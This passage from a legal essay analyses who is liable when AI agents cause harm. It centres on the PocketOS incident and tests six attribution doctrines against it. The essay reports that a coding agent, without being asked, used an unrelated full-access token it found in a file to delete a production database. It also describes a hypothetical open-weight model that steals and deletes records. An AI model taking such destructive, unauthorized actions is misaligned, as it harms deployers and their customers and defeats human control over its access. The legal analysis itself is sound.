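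The last difference is that people can share liability without having worked together. Two drivers who never met can both be liable for the same crash, whereas a picture often has a single author, and joint authors normally have to have worked together. A test that looks for whoever came nearest to causing the harm would therefore make a court choose one person when it could hold several liable.

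Having many defendants does not always help the victim, though, because each can blame the others, and each may have skipped a precaution that somebody else seemed likely to take. Britain's insurance scheme for self-driving cars avoids this problem, which suggests that the law can give a victim one obvious place to claim even when several people were at fault.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depended on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote about thirty hours later, while he was angry with his suppliers. One of them was Railway, the cloud company that stored the database.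 Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, agrees with Crane's on most of the events.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate area for tests, when it found a mismatch in login details. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this, it used a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, which it found in a file unrelated to its job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also gave full control of the account. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production data, in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

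The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported. The lasting harm was therefore a ruined weekend and the cost of the repairs.

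When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed rules it said it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model generates an explanation of its actions in the same way as any other text. One of the rules it quoted was never to guess. Another barred destructive commands in git, the program that developers use to track changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent did not literally break that rule, though any sensible employee would have understood that it also covered the volume.

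The agent broke its instructions but did not exceed its access. The token was valid, and Railway's system handled the command as it would have handled one from any of the customer's own programs. The two companies disagree about whose fault that was. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits the setup process did not make it obvious which kind to pick.

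Railway also had a safeguard that gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but deletions by a program were immediate. Another customer had asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that such deletions were permanent and that this was documented. By 1 May, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the 48-hour delay also applied to deletions by programs.

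### Six tests on one deletion

In this case the developers were Anthropic, for the model, and Cursor, for the coding tool. PocketOS was the deployer, and the user was whoever gave the agent its job. Railway had none of these roles. PocketOS was also a victim, but the rental firms matter more here because they had no part in running the agent.

Nobody conceived or directed this deletion. If the effective-cause test requires an original conception, as the U.S. Supreme Court required of Sarony, no one meets it. If the test only compares candidates, as Brett did, it probably points to the user, who came nearest. That is a worrying way to assign blame, because the nearest person will often have had little say in how the system worked. *Operational Agency* describes a fatal collision in 2018 between an Uber self-driving test car and a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges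 against Uber and charged the safety driver instead. The driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, had been distracted and was hardly blameless.

The volitional-conduct test also fails to attribute the deletion to anyone. The user chose to start a session of work on the test system, but no person's choice triggered the deletion. A court could loosen the test so that starting the session was enough, but it would then no longer be a test of volition.

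Under the control-over-expression test, a person would answer only for the parts of the event that he or she determined. Nobody determined that the agent would delete a volume, so nobody would answer for the deletion itself. But the test is still useful because it separates each party's contribution. PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Railway made deletion instant and did not ask for confirmation. Cursor designed the safeguards that were supposed to stop destructive commands. A judge dividing the damages among several defendants could start from a list like this.

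The arrangements test gives a clearer answer. PocketOS chose the agent, gave it access to company files and created the token, so it made the arrangements that gave the agent its power. PocketOS can object that it arranged for repairs to a test system, not for a deletion. In copyright, this kind of objection has some weight, because a broad reading of "arrangements" gives someone a right over a work they never thought about. For liability, the broad reading is better because it encourages companies to think about the permissions they set.

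The test is less suitable when the person who arranges and pays for an agent has no access to its settings. An investor who pays a start-up's software bills may have made an arrangement, but could not have prevented anything the agent did.

The programmed-assent test mainly concerns PocketOS and Railway. If the deletion command was PocketOS's own message, Railway was entitled to obey it. PocketOS can argue that the command fell outside the agent's purpose, which was to write code, not to manage storage. Railway would answer that a customer who leaves a master key in a file makes anyone who uses it appear to have authority. This is a decent argument, but it is weaker because Railway did not make clear that the key was a master key. The test does not settle what the rental firms can claim, because they neither sent nor received a command. Their best claim is probably that PocketOS broke its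 contracts with them.

The own-statement test covers statements, so a court would have to extend it to cover a deletion. It could ask whether a company's system selected the harmful act or carried out someone else's selection. Railway's system carried out a command, as a newsagent sells a paper someone else wrote. The agent selected the deletion, so the companies behind the agent would be responsible for it. If judges followed the Hamm ruling on the cosmetic clinic's chatbot, the rental firms could hold PocketOS responsible as the deployer. PocketOS would then seek compensation from Cursor, and Cursor perhaps from Anthropic.

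| Test | Whom it picks | Does it always pick someone? | Could that person have prevented the harm? | Does it work for unforeseen acts? | What records would prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective cause | The user, or nobody | Only if it compares candidates | Perhaps, by supervising the agent | Poorly | Prompts and work instructions |
| Volitional conduct | Nobody | No | Nobody to ask | No | A log of who gave each command |
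| Arrangements | PocketOS | Nearly always | Yes, by storing the token elsewhere | Yes | Accounts, invoices and permission settings |
| Control over expression | Nobody, for the choice to delete | No | Nobody to ask | No | A full history of prompts and settings |
| Programmed assent | PocketOS, if the command was within the agent's purpose | No | Yes, by limiting the token | Yes, within that purpose | The agent's instructions and the token's permissions |
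| Own statement, extended to acts | PocketOS, then Cursor or Anthropic | Nearly always | Yes, each in part | Yes | A log showing which system selected the command |

The tests that require a human decision about the particular act do not work for AI agents, because people use agents to avoid making those decisions. The other three tests require a decision to put a system to work, and they mostly attribute the agent's actions to PocketOS.

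None of the six tests attributes the agent's actions to Railway, which could have prevented the damage at the lowest cost. Railway had already built a 48-hour delay for its website, and it extended the delay to programs within about a week of the incident. Under Judge Learned Hand's comparison of cost and risk, that is a strong sign of negligence, although the rental firms' losses were mostly financial and so hard to recover in negligence. The tests can identify who answers for the agent, but a court still needs the ordinary law of negligence to hold someone liable who only increased the losses from the agent's mistake.

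### Agents that hire agents

Attribution becomes harder when one agent launches other agents. In an example from *Operational Agency*, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a comprehensive report on market trends. CreatorBot designs and launches several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user did not choose any of that material, so the volitional-conduct test does not attribute the copying to him. The usual alternatives are also weak. A general request does not show that the user knew about the copying, and he may have had no practical ability to supervise it. The developer will point out that its product has many lawful uses.

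The arrangements test still works here, because all the bots run on one person's account and would not exist without it. The test is less certain when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose the PocketOS agent had hired another firm's database-repair agent for £5 and passed it the token, and the repair agent had deleted the volume. PocketOS arranged for an agent that could hire help, and the repair firm arranged for an agent that accepted the job. The extended own-statement test would favour attributing the deletion to the repair firm, since its system selected that action.

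A court can hold both firms responsible, the repair firm for the deletion and PocketOS for letting its agent hand over the token. Blame is easier to divide this way than credit. Proof would be the bigger problem, because each firm would have only its own half of the log. If the repair agent had hired a third agent, the victim might need records from a company she had never heard of.

Sometimes agents cause harm together although no single agent does anything that looks wrong. *Operational Agency* cites an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to charge above competitive levels without communicating or being programmed to collude. If shops use such algorithms, the harm is visible only when somebody compares all their prices. Each shop is clearly responsible for its own price, but none of the six tests identifies who is responsible for the overall pattern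 of high prices, because every test starts from one particular output.

### Users who cannot be found

Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so the developer has no account, payment or log connecting a user with what the model does. Suppose an unknown person runs such a model, tells it to find something valuable online and goes to bed. The model comes across the PocketOS token, copies the customer records and deletes the originals.

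The arrangements test attributes the harm to this person, who could clearly have prevented it. The rental firms still get nothing, because they cannot find him. The problem is finding him, not deciding who is responsible, as it is when a burglar wears gloves. A test can therefore assign responsibility in every case and still leave some victims without compensation.

The developer is much easier to find. But it made the same arrangements for everybody who downloaded the model and has no control over the copies, so it would be unfair to treat every theft by a stranger as the developer's own act. The developer did decide to release the model in a form that nobody could monitor or withdraw, and a court could examine whether it had tested the model properly first. The developer can answer that question about its care at the time of release from its own records. Railway's 48-hour delay would also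 have saved the originals, whoever the thief was.

### The agent as a tool

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, thinks people make these cases sound stranger than they are. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to what Brinsa quotes as "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports his main argument that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson added that when AI companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what people told it to do.

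Ferguson thinks regulators should find out whether product liability and consumer protection laws are enough before legislators pass new ones. He suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers. Within days, news outlets reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR after the summer's incidents with escaped agents.

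His position is easier on developers than the Austin remarks may suggest. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people. Rytr sold more than 40 AI writing tools, one of which drafted product reviews. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, pointed out that the complaint did not identify a single published review written with the tool. A customer could use it to write an honest review or a fake one, and he argued that the same was true of pencils, typewriters and smartphones.

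Ferguson accepted that suppliers are sometimes liable for their customers' deception. In 1922 the US Supreme Court ruled against a clothing company that had sold retailers garments falsely labelled as wool. The retailers knew the truth, but the Court held the company responsible because the labels were bound to mislead shoppers. When a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, though, Ferguson would hold the supplier liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it unlawfully. His example was a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark to another firm, knew that the firm was using it to pass off other clocks, and did nothing.

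The dissent later became the agency's position. Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only two commissioners, set aside the order against Rytr in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FTC did so partly because the complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material.

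That reason is hard to reconcile with the own-statement test. The original complaint alleged that the tool added specific details to reviews that were unrelated to what the user had typed. A German court might say that those details were Rytr's own words because its system had composed them. The difference is small in practice, because a false review deceives nobody until a user posts it.

The tool view is right that an agent's autonomy does not excuse the people behind it. It also discourages companies from describing a product failure as though an employee had misbehaved. But it doesn't fit the PocketOS case very well, because nobody told the tool to delete the database. Crane and Railway agree on this, although each had reasons to blame the other. The test from the Rytr dissent doesn't fit either, since it concerns suppliers whose customers mean to break the law, and PocketOS only wanted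 its test system repaired.

Brinsa proposes a version that fits better, separating what an agent's instructions allow from what its access allows. He observes that access usually determines how much damage is possible. PocketOS did not tell the agent to delete anything, but PocketOS and Railway together gave it the ability to do so. Under this version, whoever gave the agent its access is responsible, and a record of permissions is often easier to interpret than a record of prompts. Brinsa also notes that Ferguson's remarks are not law. Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to create a de facto federal standard for logging, but a conference remark is weak support for that prediction.

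### Reading fault from the system's conduct

Mukherjee and Chang, who wrote *Operational Agency*, think that the tool view gives up too much evidence. An AI system has no guilty mind, but its conduct may reveal what the people behind it intended, foresaw or neglected. They propose that courts examine three features of the system, each as a stand-in for something that the law normally looks for in a person:

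- how it pursued its goal, in place of intent;
- what it predicted, in place of foresight;
- what safeguards it had, in place of reasonable care.

A court would then draw a graph of everyone involved, human and machine, and use these findings to divide responsibility among the people. The paper calls this a "permeable" legal fiction because a court looks through the machine to the human choices behind it, whereas legal personhood for the machine might let the people who made those choices avoid responsibility. The paper compares it with a Roman rule about slaves, who had no legal personality but could trade with a fund their master gave them. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered. For other deals connected with the fund, he was liable only up to its value.

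At PocketOS, the agent's conduct shows that it was trying to fix a login problem, so nothing suggests that anyone intended the data loss. It also searched unrelated files for a token, which is a reason to ask why Cursor's tool let it do that without approval. On foresight, the agent said it guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. The safeguards were mostly unenforced written rules. A court that followed this method would probably assign some responsibility to PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, but it would need to know more about the model before assigning any to Anthropic.

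The method is most useful where a bad outcome looks like a freak accident. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian who was trapped underneath it after a collision. The investigation found that the car's sensors had detected the person, but its software had classified the event as a side collision, so the car pulled over as programmed. The records of the system's conduct thus revealed a human omission in the design of the post-crash manoeuvre, which did not properly allow for a person under the car.

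The weak part is using evidence of an agent's goal as a stand-in for a person's intent, because an agent may pursue a harmful goal that nobody gave it. If a court treated that goal as the deployer's intent, it could convict a person for a state of mind that nobody had. The stand-in is safer in a claim for compensation, where a company's carelessness is usually enough to make it liable. It also works only if the logs are preserved, and the companies that keep them will often be the defendants.

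### Agents with legal duties of their own

Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed works on governing AI agents. They found that some writers treat an agent as a tool or a system that pursues a goal, and others as the representative of a particular principal. *Law-Following AI* by O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), one of the works they list, makes the less common argument that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, and that developers should design agents to obey them, at least where the stakes are high.

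O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be loyal to their users only within the law. A human henchman may refuse to commit a crime out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent designed only to serve its user might do whatever the user asked. The law could give an agent duties for this purpose without giving it rights, which would make it a legal actor but not a full legal person.

A duty of this kind gives courts a standard for the agent's conduct. A human contractor who found a key in someone else's drawer, used it to enter a warehouse and threw out the contents without checking whose they were would plainly have broken a duty of care. If the PocketOS agent had the same duty, the rental firms could rely on its breach without proving that any particular engineer had been careless. This would also remove the technical obstacle to holding deployers vicariously liable for their agents.

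PocketOS is a difficult example for this proposal too, because the agent already had rules and didn't follow them. Crane concluded that rules in a prompt are only advice and must be enforced through tokens and confirmation steps. O'Keefe and colleagues could fairly reply that they want developers to build obedience into the system, not just add instructions to its prompt. But developers cannot yet do this reliably, so for now a legal duty would be more useful for judging an agent's conduct afterwards than for preventing harm.

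If the agent breaks the duty, a court would still have to attribute the breach to someone to decide who pays, and under the arrangements test that would again be PocketOS. That is reasonable when the rental firms are the claimants. When PocketOS claims for its own losses, the test would attribute the breach to the claimant, so PocketOS would have to rely on its contracts with Cursor and Railway or prove that one of them was at fault.
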